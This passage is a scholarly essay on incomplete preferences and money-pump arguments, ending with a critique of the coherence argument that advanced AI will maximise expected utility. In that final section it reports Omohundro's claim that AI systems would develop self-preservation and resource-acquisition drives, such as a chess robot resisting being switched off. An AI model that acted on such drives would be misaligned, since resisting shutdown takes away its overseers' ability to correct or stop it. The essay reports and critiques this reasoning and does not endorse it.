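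Petersen's formal results concern agents that discover choices they hadn't thought possible. Suppose the person gives up law for the clarinet, believing that this is the end of the matter, and then unexpectedly gets an offer of the soured law career. Under an extended version of the rule, they must not take anything if they know that they could have had something better before. They therefore have to keep the clarinet, although they have a gap between it and the new offer. This is trammelling, but Petersen proves that it has limits when there is no chance involved:

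- If the discovery adds new choices but no new outcomes, the agent's choice among the outcomes it originally found acceptable stays arbitrary.
- If new outcomes appear and preferences are transitive, the choice stays arbitrary between any outcomes that have gaps between them and are not worse than any other outcome.
- Suppose also that the outcomes fall into groups, with no gaps inside a group and nothing but gaps between groups. The agent then always has at least as many outcomes to choose among arbitrarily as there are groups.

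The grouping in the last result is a strong assumption. It would fit someone who couldn't rank any law career against any clarinet career, however good or bad. It doesn't fit the person in the career example, who prefers the clarinet to a law career soured ten times. They can compare that soured career with both the original law career and the clarinet, but they can't compare the original with the clarinet, so their options don't divide into such groups. The second result still covers this person. However many offers they have refused, they can choose either of two careers they can't rank, as long as neither is worse than any other career they know about.

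## What is left of expected utility theory without completeness?

Gustafsson relies on completeness to defend the other axioms of expected utility theory, so those axioms lose some of their support if a rational agent may have preferential gaps. Some of his money pumps still work on agents with gaps.

### Which money pumps survive

The table gives one example of what each requirement rules out. As before, ApC is the prospect that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

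| Requirement | Example of what it rules out | Does the argument assume completeness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acyclicity | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | no |
| Strong acyclicity | A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A | no |
| Independence for constant outcomes | ApC ≻ BpC, but BpD ≻ ApD | no |
| Weak independence | A ≻ B, but BpC ≻ ApC | no |
| Transitivity | A ≻ B ≻ C, but A ∥ C | yes |
| Strong independence | A ≻ B, but ApC ∥ BpC | yes, and transitivity |
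| Continuity | A ≻ B ≻ C, but B ≻ ApC for every p below 1 | yes, and transitivity and strong independence |

The Upfront pump works against any strict cycle. Petersen's rule for agents with preferential gaps assumes strong acyclicity, a condition from Suzumura that rules out strict cycles and also cycles in which some links are indifferences. Gustafsson turns the latter into strict cycles by souring the options. An agent who follows Petersen's rule can therefore accept this pump's conclusion and keep its gaps. Independence for constant outcomes covers the choices that many people make in Allais's and Ellsberg's problems.

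Transitivity is different because an agent with a gap between A and C has no preference that would make it give up A for C. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that Gustafsson's 2010 money-pump argument for transitivity also assumed completeness, and that transitivity may be less compelling if gaps are permissible.

The argument for strong independence breaks down for a similar reason. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee but is indifferent between a coin toss for tea or water and a coin toss for coffee or water. Gustafsson sours the tea slightly enough that they still prefer it to coffee. The toss for the soured tea is worse than the toss for the original tea, so by transitivity it is also worse than the toss for coffee. They therefore prefer the soured tea to coffee but the coffee toss to the soured-tea toss, and the Independence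 Money Pump exploits this reversal. If they have a preferential gap between the original tosses rather than being indifferent, souring the tea needn't create a preference between the tosses, so the argument fails.

Gustafsson calls his case for continuity "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the chance of a second bar. If they hold a prospect that will almost certainly give them two bars but carries a tiny risk of death, they will pay a fixed sum to remove the risk, however small it is. Whoever takes the payment gives up almost nothing, but the payer does get something, so Gustafsson has to assume that it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. That is a stronger assumption than he needs for the other pumps, and people who think death is infinitely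 worse than missing a candy bar will reject it.

Without completeness, money pumps show at most that an agent shouldn't have a preference cycle containing a strict preference, and shouldn't reverse a strict preference when the same chance of a third option is mixed into both options.

### Unanimity among utility functions

The usual theory of incomplete preferences keeps much more than this. It drops completeness and retains transitivity, a full version of independence and a form of continuity. It extends the idea of the two career rankings by replacing the single utility function with a set U:

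X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o) for every u in U

The agent prefers X to Y if every function in the set rates X at least as high as Y and at least one rates it higher. The agent has a gap between X and Y if one function rates X higher and another rates Y higher. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) points out that some economic decision makers consist of several agents, each with a utility function.

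McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, trace the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who envisioned it but didn't develop it. They credit Aumann with the first systematic treatment. Their own theorems include one for agents who meet three conditions:

- Preorder: X ≿ X, and if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Strong independence, in a version that works in both directions: X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
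- Mixture continuity: if XpY ≻ Z for every p above 0, however small, then Y ≿ Z.

If an agent's preferences meet the three conditions, some set of utility functions represents them, as long as the possible outcomes can be put in a list, even an infinite one, and each prospect has finitely many of them. Conversely, any preferences represented by such a set meet the three conditions.

Under strong independence, whether X ≿ Y depends only on how the probabilities change between Y and X, because any chance the two prospects share cancels out. We can draw each change as an arrow. If an agent welcomes two changes, it also welcomes their sum, by transitivity, and any change in the same direction as either, by independence. So the welcome changes form a cone. A utility function separates the changes that raise expected utility from those that lower it, with a flat boundary between them. If preferences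 are complete, the agent welcomes every change or its reverse, so the cone fills half the space and one utility function describes it. If preferences are incomplete, the cone is narrower, and it takes several flat boundaries to enclose it, each supplied by a different utility function.

The theorem breaks down when there are too many outcomes to list, such as every possible quantity of a good. McCarthy and colleagues show that in such cases there are always some preferences that meet all three conditions but no set of utility functions represents. They also find a weaker condition that restores the theorem. There must be a list of comparisons such that any difference in value is at most a finite multiple of some difference on the list. These complications matter little for ordinary decisions, which involve a limited number of outcomes.

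The set of functions is not unique, and this affects choice. If two functions both rank X above Y, so does their average, so adding the average to the set leaves every preference unchanged. But the philosopher Isaac Levi held that an option is admissible only if it is best on at least one permissible evaluation of the options. Suppose law scores 10 on one function and 0 on the other, the clarinet scores 0 and 10, and a third career scores 6 on both. With only these two functions, the third career is inadmissible, because another career scores 10 on each. Adding the average makes it admissible, because it then scores 6 against 5 for each of the others. Two agents with identical preferences could therefore face different restrictions, depending on which functions we use to describe them.

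A set can also represent incomplete beliefs. Bewley varied the probabilities and kept a single utility function, while Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane allowed both to vary. Robert Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* pairs each probability distribution with its own utility function, in which the value of an outcome may depend on the circumstances. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), Zaffalon and Miranda point out that these theories don't all use the same axioms, especially for continuity. They recommend taking the cone as basic, because it can also describe agents who violate continuity.

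Gustafsson's money pumps support transitivity and strong independence only for agents whose preferences are already complete, so a theory with sets of utility functions needs other reasons to accept both. McCarthy and colleagues find strong independence plausible when mixing represents uncertainty. It would be a bad rule for mixing coffee, milk and sugar, because the ingredients affect each other's taste, but only one outcome of a lottery ever occurs, so the outcomes can't interact in that way. Anyone who also doubts transitivity can use a weaker theory based on work by Hara, Ok and Riella, which *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* extends. Roughly, it uses several groups of utility functions, and X ≿ Y if every function in at least one group gives X at least as much expected utility as Y.

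In 1988 Seidenfeld compared two departures from expected utility theory, one that gives up independence and one that gives up ordering, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. He argued that giving up independence leads to incoherence over a series of choices, and that an approach like Levi's, which gives up ordering instead, avoids this. The money pumps partly support him. Every function in a set respects independence, so an agent whose preferences come from the set never has A ≻ B together with BpC ≻ ApC, and the gambler's organiser can't make it pay to avoid information. The agent can still move from law to the clarinet to the soured law career, but nothing forces it to unless it accepts something like Gustafsson's precaution principle.

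### A dollar in one of two boxes

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare published a case that tests whether this theory is a good guide to choice. A fair coin toss determined which of two boxes holds A and which holds B, and the person choosing doesn't know the result. They prefer neither A nor B, and a small improvement to either wouldn't change that. One of the boxes also contains a dollar. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening and disagree about whether the person must take the box with the dollar.

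Suppose that A and B have the same scores as the two careers, and that the dollar adds 1 to both.

| | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain box | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
| Sweetened box | B+ (1, 11) | A+ (11, 1) | (6, 6) |

Both rankings favour the sweetened box, and so does any other utility function that puts A+ above A and B+ above B. The expected utility of the sweetened box minus that of the plain one is

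½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)]

and both brackets are positive. Hare's rule, which he calls prospectism, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some utility function that completes the person's preferences. The plain box never does, so the person must take the dollar.

The principle of stochastic dominance supports the same choice without using utilities. Under this principle, people should prefer one gamble to another if it gives them the same chances of better outcomes. The plain box gives an even chance of A or B, and the sweetened box gives an even chance of A+ or B+. Which prize goes with heads and which with tails shouldn't matter.

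Miriam Schoenfield, and separately Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, argue that the person may take either box. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between A and B+, and the person doesn't prefer B+. If it landed tails, the choice is between B and A+, and they don't prefer A+. So they know that, either way, they wouldn't prefer the sweetened box if they could see inside both. It seems odd to require them to have a preference that they know they would lose if they learned more.

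Francis and Gustafsson reply that people shouldn't always adopt the attitudes they would have with full information. Suppose one box holds A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other holds A on heads and A+ on tails. A fully informed person wouldn't be indifferent between the boxes, but someone who doesn't know how the coin landed should be. So anyone who thinks a future lack of preference should carry over to the present needs to explain why a future lack of indifference doesn't.

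Defenders of choosing either box can appeal instead to the purpose of decision theory, which is to help people get outcomes that they prefer. Francis and Gustafsson consider how to make this precise. One way is to ignore any state of the world in which the person has no preference between the outcomes, and to compare gambles by the states that remain. This leads to a cycle:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
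| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 ≻ G2 because G1 is better in state 1 and there are preferential gaps in the other two states. Likewise, G2 ≻ G3 because of state 2, and G3 ≻ G1 because of state 3.

Francis and Gustafsson look instead at the considerations behind each outcome. In their version, the choice is between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. The sweetener is an extra dollar of salary. Each box gives the same chance of the more fulfilling career, but the sweetened box offers slightly more money overall. So salary favours the sweetened box, and neither consideration favours the plain one.

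They also offer a direct argument for taking the dollar. Call someone coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if they don't mind which of the two goes with heads and which with tails. Someone who can't rank an apple and an orange still prefers either one to poison, and should be coin-flip indifferent between each fruit and poison. The argument extends this to the two fruits, using four gambles over three equally likely states:

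| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | apple | orange | poison |
| G2 | poison | orange | apple |
| G3 | orange | poison | apple |
| G4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping a fruit with poison between two states. The sure-thing principle lets the person ignore a state in which two gambles have the same outcome, so they are indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, they are indifferent between G1 and G4. Both gambles give poison in state 3, so by the sure-thing principle the person doesn't mind whether the apple comes in state 1 and the orange in state 2 or the other way round. In Hare's case, they are therefore indifferent between the plain box and a plain box with its contents reversed. The sweetened box is better than the reversed one however the coin landed, so they must prefer it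 to the plain box too.

The proof relies on transitivity and on a version of independence that covers indifference, and Gustafsson's pumps support neither for people with preference gaps. Francis and Gustafsson therefore have to rely on how plausible the two principles are. But the conclusion is hard to reject, because someone who accepts both principles but cares which fruit goes with which state must also care how at least one of the fruits is paired with poison, although everyone agrees that poison is worse.

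If either box is permissible, the person is also vulnerable to a version of the simple pump. Before finding out how the coin landed, they could swap the sweetened box for the plain one, and then swap that for another plain box containing the other prize. However the coin landed, each swap exchanges prizes between which they have a gap. They end up with the prize that was in the sweetened box, but without the dollar. Someone required to prefer the sweetened box would refuse the first swap.

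### Peterson's objection to Hare's rule

Martin Peterson objected in 2015 that Hare's rule lets a person lose money over a series of choices. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) restates the objection. The person starts with A+ and can swap it for B, which is permissible because some completion of their preferences puts B above A+. They can then swap B for A, because a different completion puts A above B. They can then pay a little to swap A for A+, which they strictly prefer, and end up where they started but with less money. Peterson called this a weak money pump because it is non-forcing. He concluded that Hare's rule can't be a correct theory of rational choice.

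Kaivanto's answer uses all the completions at once. Only three strict orders of A+, A and B put A+ above A, with B first, second or last. Kaivanto treats these orders as ballots and adds up the points with the Borda count, a voting method that here gives two points for first place and one for second.

| Option | Points if B is first | Points if B is second | Points if B is last | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
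| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A+ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A person who chooses by these totals won't give up A+ for B, so the pump can't begin.

This works by replacing the gaps with a complete ranking. The ranking also depends on which option has a sweetened version. If the three options were A, B and B+, the same count would put B+ first, A second and B last, so A would now rank above B. Kaivanto describes the task as inferring preferences that the person doesn't know yet. That description may fit someone with a hidden ranking, but a person with a real gap has no ranking to discover. Thornley's rule against taking anything worse than what one has refused also blocks the pump, and it leaves the person free to choose between A+ and B.

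The philosopher Brian Hedden devised a related puzzle that has no coin. On Monday you can put $50 into a box with tickets for a safari or a box with tickets for a scuba holiday, and on Tuesday you take one box. You can't rank the holidays, and $50 doesn't change that. If you put the money with the safari and then take the scuba holiday, you could have had the same holiday and $50 as well. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, argues that the puzzle brings three attractive claims into conflict:

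- Preferences can be incomplete.
- An option is permissible if you don't prefer any other available option to it.
- It is impermissible to take the box without the money on Tuesday.

Bradley keeps the claims about incompleteness and about Tuesday, and gives up the idea that a choice is permissible whenever no option is better. Others have proposed that in choosing where to put the money, you identify with one of the complete rankings and then keep following it. A set of utility functions doesn't settle the matter, because on Monday every function rates the safari with the money above the safari without it, and likewise for scuba, but by Tuesday the functions disagree about which of the two remaining boxes is better. When a coin determines the contents of the boxes, the person makes only one choice, so the functions' agreement is enough to secure the dollar.

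### Apples, oranges and independence

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) finds a different problem for sets of utility functions. A consumer wants more apples and more oranges, and would prefer gaining one of each to keeping what they have, but has no settled exchange rate between the fruits. They have a gap between keeping what they have and each of two trades, one giving up two oranges for four apples and the other giving up two apples for four oranges.

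Suppose a coin toss decides which of these two trades the consumer makes. On average they gain one apple and one orange, so they would seem to prefer the toss to doing nothing. Yet they don't prefer either trade to doing nothing, and they are certain to make one of them. Under Lederman's principle of negative dominance, you can prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second, so the consumer can't prefer the toss.

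If the consumer values each fruit in proportion to its quantity, independence implies the opposite answer. In the proof, (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges.

1. A toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) is exactly as good as doing nothing, and so is a toss between (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. By independence, a lottery with a quarter chance of each of these four results is also as good as doing nothing.
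3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4), and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence, the lottery is now better than doing nothing.
4. The results (0, 4) and (−4, 4) differ only in apples, so an even chance of each is as good as (−2, 4). Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2). By independence, an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is therefore better than doing nothing.

Lederman shows that the conflict remains even if we assume decreasing returns to each fruit, or some aversion to risk. One could deny that the consumer has gaps for both trades, but someone who treats apples and oranges alike will have both gaps or neither. A set of utility functions can respect negative dominance if it includes every function that never rates having more fruit as worse, because some of those functions penalise any loss of fruit so heavily that doing nothing has higher expected utility. But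 an agent with that set doesn't value either fruit in proportion to its quantity, and Lederman thinks a rational agent could value fruit that way.

Lederman explores giving up independence, and proves that negative dominance is consistent with two other principles. The first is that a lottery is worth its average whenever the consumer can compare all its possible outcomes with each other. The second is a stricter form of stochastic dominance. Under the standard definition, a 70% chance of two apples and two oranges, and otherwise nothing, dominates a one-third chance each of two apples, two oranges, or two of both. That can't be right, because only the first lottery can leave you with nothing. Lederman's definition instead requires that equal chances in the two lotteries can be paired so that the dominant lottery's outcome is always at least as good. The sweetened box passes this test, since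 A+ can be paired with A and B+ with B. So someone who accepts negative dominance can still take Hare's dollar and turn down the fruit toss.

The drawback is that Lederman's theory violates independence in a strange way. In the theory, each of the tosses in step 1 is as good as doing nothing, but a coin toss between them isn't. People who violate independence in Allais's problem can say that they care about the security of a guaranteed prize. Lederman doesn't see how that explanation could apply here, and leaves open what could justify the violation.

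Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance. In their counterexample, you can accept a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation, or take a gamble that is equally likely to give you $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. You might have a gap between the certain package and each of the gamble's two possible outcomes. But if you value money and vacation in proportion to their amounts, the gamble is worth $150,000 and 30 days on average, which is worse than the certain package in both respects. So it seems reasonable to prefer the certain package.

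Defenders of negative dominance can repeat that nobody receives an average package. Francis and Gustafsson hold that overall preferences between outcomes shouldn't matter apart from the considerations behind them. Here those considerations are pay and vacation, and you can add up each one across the possible results before comparing the options. This is convincing for salaries and days off, which come in units, but it is harder to say what Sartre's student would add up when choosing between his mother and the Free French.

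## What had the arguments about AI coherence overlooked?

The coherence argument predicts that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. It works only if preferential gaps lead to losses, but most of the writers who made the argument never mentioned these gaps.

### Omohundro's argument

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that the behaviour of an AI system that keeps rewriting its own software is predictable, because self-improvement would make such systems converge on the economic agent that von Neumann had described. He expected them all to develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. Omohundro presented the paper at the Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI, and revised it in January 2008.

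Two months later Omohundro gave a ten-minute version in Memphis, and *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript. In his example, a robot that only wants to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. He bases this on the expected utility theorem, which he says implies that any agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some utility function or be open to exploitation. He defines exploitation as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would drive in circles and never get anywhere better.

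He also explains why the argument should apply more to AI than to people or animals. Competitors and predators can only exploit the irrationalities they have discovered. A self-improving system would search its own design for every weakness that anyone could exploit, and remove them all if this didn't take too many resources.

In the talk, Omohundro credits the theorem to von Neumann and says that Robert Aumann and others extended it in the early 1960s. He was probably thinking of a 1963 article on subjective probability by Francis Anscombe and Aumann. A year earlier, Aumann had published his article on utility theory without completeness.

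### Where completeness went missing

Omohundro's proof is in an appendix to the 2007 paper. The mathematician Warren Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, goes through it step by step:

1. A trader can lead an agent with cyclic preferences round the cycle and charge for each step. So an agent that isn't exploitable has "transitive (acyclic)" preferences.
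2. Suppose an agent values a coin toss between A and B at more than the average of its values for A and B. A bookie can sell it the toss, flip the coin and buy back whichever prize comes up. The bookie makes a profit on average, and can repeat the trick until the profit is practically certain. If the agent values the toss at too little, the bookie does the reverse.
3. An agent that maximises expected utility never goes round in a circle, so nobody can exploit it in these ways.

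Each of the proof's first two steps relies on an unstated assumption of completeness, although Smith admires the proof because it "hardly depends on any axioms at all".

In the first step, "acyclic" and "transitive" mean different things. The person choosing between law and the clarinet prefers law (A) to soured law (A−) and has a preferential gap between each of these and the clarinet (B). Their preferences contain no cycle, but no utility function can represent them because of the gaps.

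In the second step, the bookie assumes that the agent has one price for each thing. Suppose an agent judges a painting by two rankings, and the painting is worth £100 on one and £200 on the other. The agent prefers to buy at any price below £100 and to sell at any price above £200. At prices in between, it has no preference about trading. The bookie profits only if the agent buys for more than it later sells for. An agent that trades only when it prefers to, as in Bewley's theory, will never do that. An agent that also accepts trades it has no preference about might, but its preferences don't require those trades.

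Omohundro's treatment of gambles is a simplified version of the argument in *Making Book Against Oneself*, a 1987 article by the economist Jerry Green. Green was defending the independence axiom, though he described his result as only qualified support for it. He took the other axioms, including completeness, for granted.

Smith then applies the theorem to whole societies and concludes that any society must act like a utility maximiser or lose out to its rivals. A society that acts only when every citizen agrees is a counterexample. Its preferences have a gap wherever its citizens disagree, but no series of trades can bring it back to where it started. Every citizen would have to prefer each new option to the last, so at least one citizen would need cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz's married couple lost money on their boat because either of them could make a swap alone. If each swap had needed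 both to agree, one of them would have refused at some point. Such a society does pass up deals that most of its members want, but that is a different drawback from being exploited.

### Yudkowsky's version

The most widely cited version of the argument is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He begins with someone who pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom. He calls this "just one instance of a large family of coherence theorems". In his view, the theorems all lead to probabilities and utilities, and no rival framework has comparable support.

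Most of the essay is about exchange rates. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange and makes three trades:

| After | Apples | Oranges | Apples per orange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8 | 1 | |
| Buying two oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Selling one orange | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Selling another orange | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Alice has lost three apples and gained nothing. Yudkowsky claims that if no consistent set of exchange rates can explain someone's trades, then some other series of trades would have given them more of one good and no less of any other. He makes the same point about Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save lives. If Robert gives up eight elderly patients to save two children, and elsewhere twice gives up one child to save two elderly patients, he has lost four elderly patients overall without saving any more children. His choices should therefore fit some consistent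 weighting of young and old lives, though it may be any weighting, and he may never think of it explicitly.

This is the best argument in the forum literature for expecting something like completeness, because it doesn't need an exploiter or even a cycle. It works for an administrator who can't rank young lives against old ones, so long as all the decisions feed into one total. If Robert knows all the options, he can pick any overall plan that no other plan beats, and some weighting will then fit his choices, at least when the options are small enough to combine freely. But this doesn't show that he had that weighting beforehand, or that he would have used it if he had started the same year again. The ranking that fits the choices of Petersen's agents can likewise change from one run to the next.

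Yudkowsky's treatment of risk uses a version of Allais's problem. Most people prefer $1 million for certain (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50% chance of $1 million (2A). The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed beforehand and heads means getting nothing. Suppose a switch selects between A and B, and it is set to A before the toss. Someone with these preferences pays a penny to move it to B, because they prefer 2B to 2A. If the coin lands tails, they now prefer 1A to 1B and pay another penny to move the switch back.

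The second offer comes as a surprise. If you knew about it, you would leave the switch alone, because you would predict that you'd move it back after tails and that the first penny would buy nothing. This is Schick's objection to the standard money pump, applied to gambles. Charging the fee at the start repairs the example, as in the pump where the gambler pays $1,000 to remove the option of swapping their ticket. The repaired version assumes that the gambler isn't resolute, a premise Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. A resolute gambler would decline to pay and then keep to the plan.

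Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that nothing in the essay is "really a coherence theorem per se". He gives intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist. For the real argument he refers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration.

Wald's theorem concerns choosing a policy before you know which of several possible worlds you are in. Roughly, if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one, your policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds. This connects avoiding waste with expected utility, but the theorem derives only the probabilities. It assumes a numerical score for how well each policy does in each world, and an agent with a preferential gap between two outcomes has no such score. Savage's theorem, which others on the forum preferred,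 assumes completeness outright and does not involve losses.

### The earlier results

Decision theorists had already published something relevant to each of the main claims in these arguments.

| Claim about AI systems | Earlier work |
| --- | --- |
| Preferences without cycles fit a utility function. | Luce published the small-improvement argument in 1958, and Aumann developed utility theory without completeness in 1962. |
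| An agent with cyclic preferences will pay at every step. | Schick pointed out in 1986 that it can foresee the loss and stop. Rabinowicz published a pump in 2000 that foresight doesn't prevent. |
| An agent with any other departure from expected utility can also be led into a loss. | Chang described the simple pump against gaps in 1997. Gustafsson and Espinoza explained in 2010 why such pumps don't force anyone to lose. |
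| The only assumption is that the agent avoids exploitation. | Hammond showed in 1988 how much depends on decision-tree separability, which Machina rejected in 1989 and McClennen in 1990. |
| Only a utility function protects an agent. | Bewley proposed the inertia rule in 1986, and Rabinowicz published the rule of keeping to a plan in 1995. |

Some of this work helps the coherence argument. In 2007 the case against cycles was weaker than Omohundro supposed, because the standard pump fails, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz strengthened it in 2020 by publishing the Upfront pump. The case against gaps has also become stronger. When Omohundro and Yudkowsky were writing, nobody had published a forcing pump against incomplete preferences that met Gustafsson's standard, and Gustafsson's Precaution pump didn't appear until 2022. If Omohundro had read the literature in 2007, he would have learned that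 his theorem had a hole, but he wouldn't have found a way to fix it.

Whether a money-pump argument counts as a theorem is partly a matter of definition, since anyone can turn one into a theorem by listing its premises as assumptions. It matters more that the list would be long. Gustafsson's argument against preferential gaps needs ten premises, and people who know the argument well reject several of them.

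### What the forums saw for themselves

Readers noticed the missing axiom early. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader pointed out that it defended only transitivity and independence, leaving out the two axioms that many economists found most suspect. The moderator who promoted the essay agreed that something was missing.

An earlier forum post, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, independently raised the problem of separability. It starts from the claim that violating independence makes you a money pump, and considers whether you could violate it only when nobody could exploit you. That would mean letting a choice at 12:01 depend on what you could have chosen at 11:59. The post rejects this with a story about two AI systems with the same preferences, one of which controls the stock markets and the other the world's nuclear weapons. If each cared about what it could have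 done itself, they would come into conflict despite having the same goals. The post infers that a consistent goal should depend only on features of the world, and then requires that such a goal rank all outcomes.

The story doesn't work against an agent that uses its past only to settle choices its preferences leave open. Suppose two systems both have a preferential gap between A− and B, but only one has previously turned down A. That one will refuse A−, while the other might take it. Even if they choose differently, neither prefers that the other had chosen otherwise, so they have no reason to fight.

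In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth described an agent that will never trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. No utility function describes this agent, but Wentworth saw nothing wrong with it. He modelled such agents as committees in which each member has a utility function and a veto. This amounts to combining inertia with a set of utility functions, which is close to what Bewley and Aumann had proposed.

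Wentworth later reversed his position in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which retracts the pizza example and argues that "incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy". On this view, an agent with incomplete preferences would do better by its own standards if it committed in advance to certain trades, and doing so would move it towards complete preferences. In Lederman's fruit example, for instance, a consumer who can't rank apples against oranges will be offered four apples for two oranges and four oranges for two apples. If they trade only for what they prefer, they will refuse both offers, though accepting both would give them two more apples and two more oranges.

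Inertia does leave the consumer worse off here, and would put them at a disadvantage under competition. But they can avoid this without an exchange rate if they know that both offers are coming, see that accepting both beats refusing both, and carry out the plan. Petersen's rule has them reject the plan of refusing both offers, and leaves their preference gaps in place. Lederman and his critics disagree about the harder case, in which a coin toss decides which of the two trades the consumer makes.

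Other writers questioned whether coherence predicts any behaviour. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So even if every advanced system maximised expected utility, we couldn't infer that it would seek resources or resist being switched off.

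Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) argues that the axioms concern what an agent would choose between hypothetical options at one time, while the predictions about AI concern what an agent does over time. To connect the two, we have to decide what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, someone who pays to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley and back may simply like round trips. If outcomes are momentary states of the world, we rule out reasonable goals, such as writing a book that somebody will read every year for a thousand years, because no single state shows whether the goal has been met. A traveller also never returns to quite the same state, because they come home older and with new memories.

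Ngo had arrived at the problem about redescribing outcomes that Machina's critics raised and Hammond accepted. Gustafsson answers it by limiting what an agent can rationally care about. That answer doesn't help predict a machine's behaviour, because a machine might care about its own history whether or not that is rational.

### From what is rational to what will happen

Omohundro asked a new question, whether anything would push an agent to meet the requirements of rationality. The philosophers who devised money pumps had little reason to ask this, because they wanted to know what rationality requires. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states the coherence argument explicitly as a prediction about how artificial general intelligence will behave, and concludes that the argument fails.

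The change of question alters what the premises have to do.

| Premise of the case for completeness | What philosophers ask | What a prediction depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferential invulnerability | Can it be a matter of luck whether your preferences are rational? | How often will the system meet offers that exploit its gaps? |
| Decision-tree separability | Can an option you have lost affect what it is rational to do? | Does the system keep track of what it turned down? |
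| Backward induction | Should a rational agent trust its own later choices? | How well can the system predict itself? |
| The irrationality of paying for what you could have kept | Is the loss evidence of a fault? | Does the loss matter to the system, its developers or its competitors? |

The most important assumption is preferential invulnerability, which lets Gustafsson conclude from one possible series of four offers that having a gap is always irrational. But a system that never meets such a series is under no pressure from it to close the gap. If someone with a gap would lose £1,000 to an exploiter, and the chance of meeting one is one in a million, then closing the gap is worth a tenth of a penny.

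Omohundro's self-improving system was meant to bridge this difference by dealing with threats before they arose, provided this didn't take too many resources. His argument depends heavily on that condition. *AI prediction case study 5*, a forum review of his argument, notes that real agents can only approximate the ideal, and that the theorem doesn't show that an AI will be driven to become a utility maximiser. A system that did want to protect itself could also either rank every pair of outcomes it might face, or remember what it has turned down and refuse anything worse. The second option looks much easier, and it doesn't change what the system wants.

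The AI researcher Katja Grace gives the most careful defence of the prediction in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agrees with Shah that coherence rules out no behaviour, but holds that it can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely. The arguments describe incentives, and because of these a system may reform its own preferences, be corrected by its makers, or lose out to more coherent competitors.

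In Grace's example, an assistant signs you up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for something very close to what you had for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that this maximises. But if the assistant wants you to have a gym membership and to keep your money, it has a reason to correct this behaviour, and so does anyone who built or pays for it. Grace expects such corrections to make systems more consistent in pursuing roughly the goals they started with.

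She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Even over hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, it hasn't been strong enough to stop people from violating independence in Allais's problem. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. This is close to Rabinowicz's doubt about whether exploitability shows irrationality.

The gym assistant gives inconsistent weight to the same things, so the pressure Grace describes applies to it directly. The pressure applies less clearly to preferential gaps, because a system that has a gap and follows Thornley's policy wastes nothing that its makers or competitors would notice. Training can only penalise losses that occur in training, so it would be unlikely to remove such a gap.

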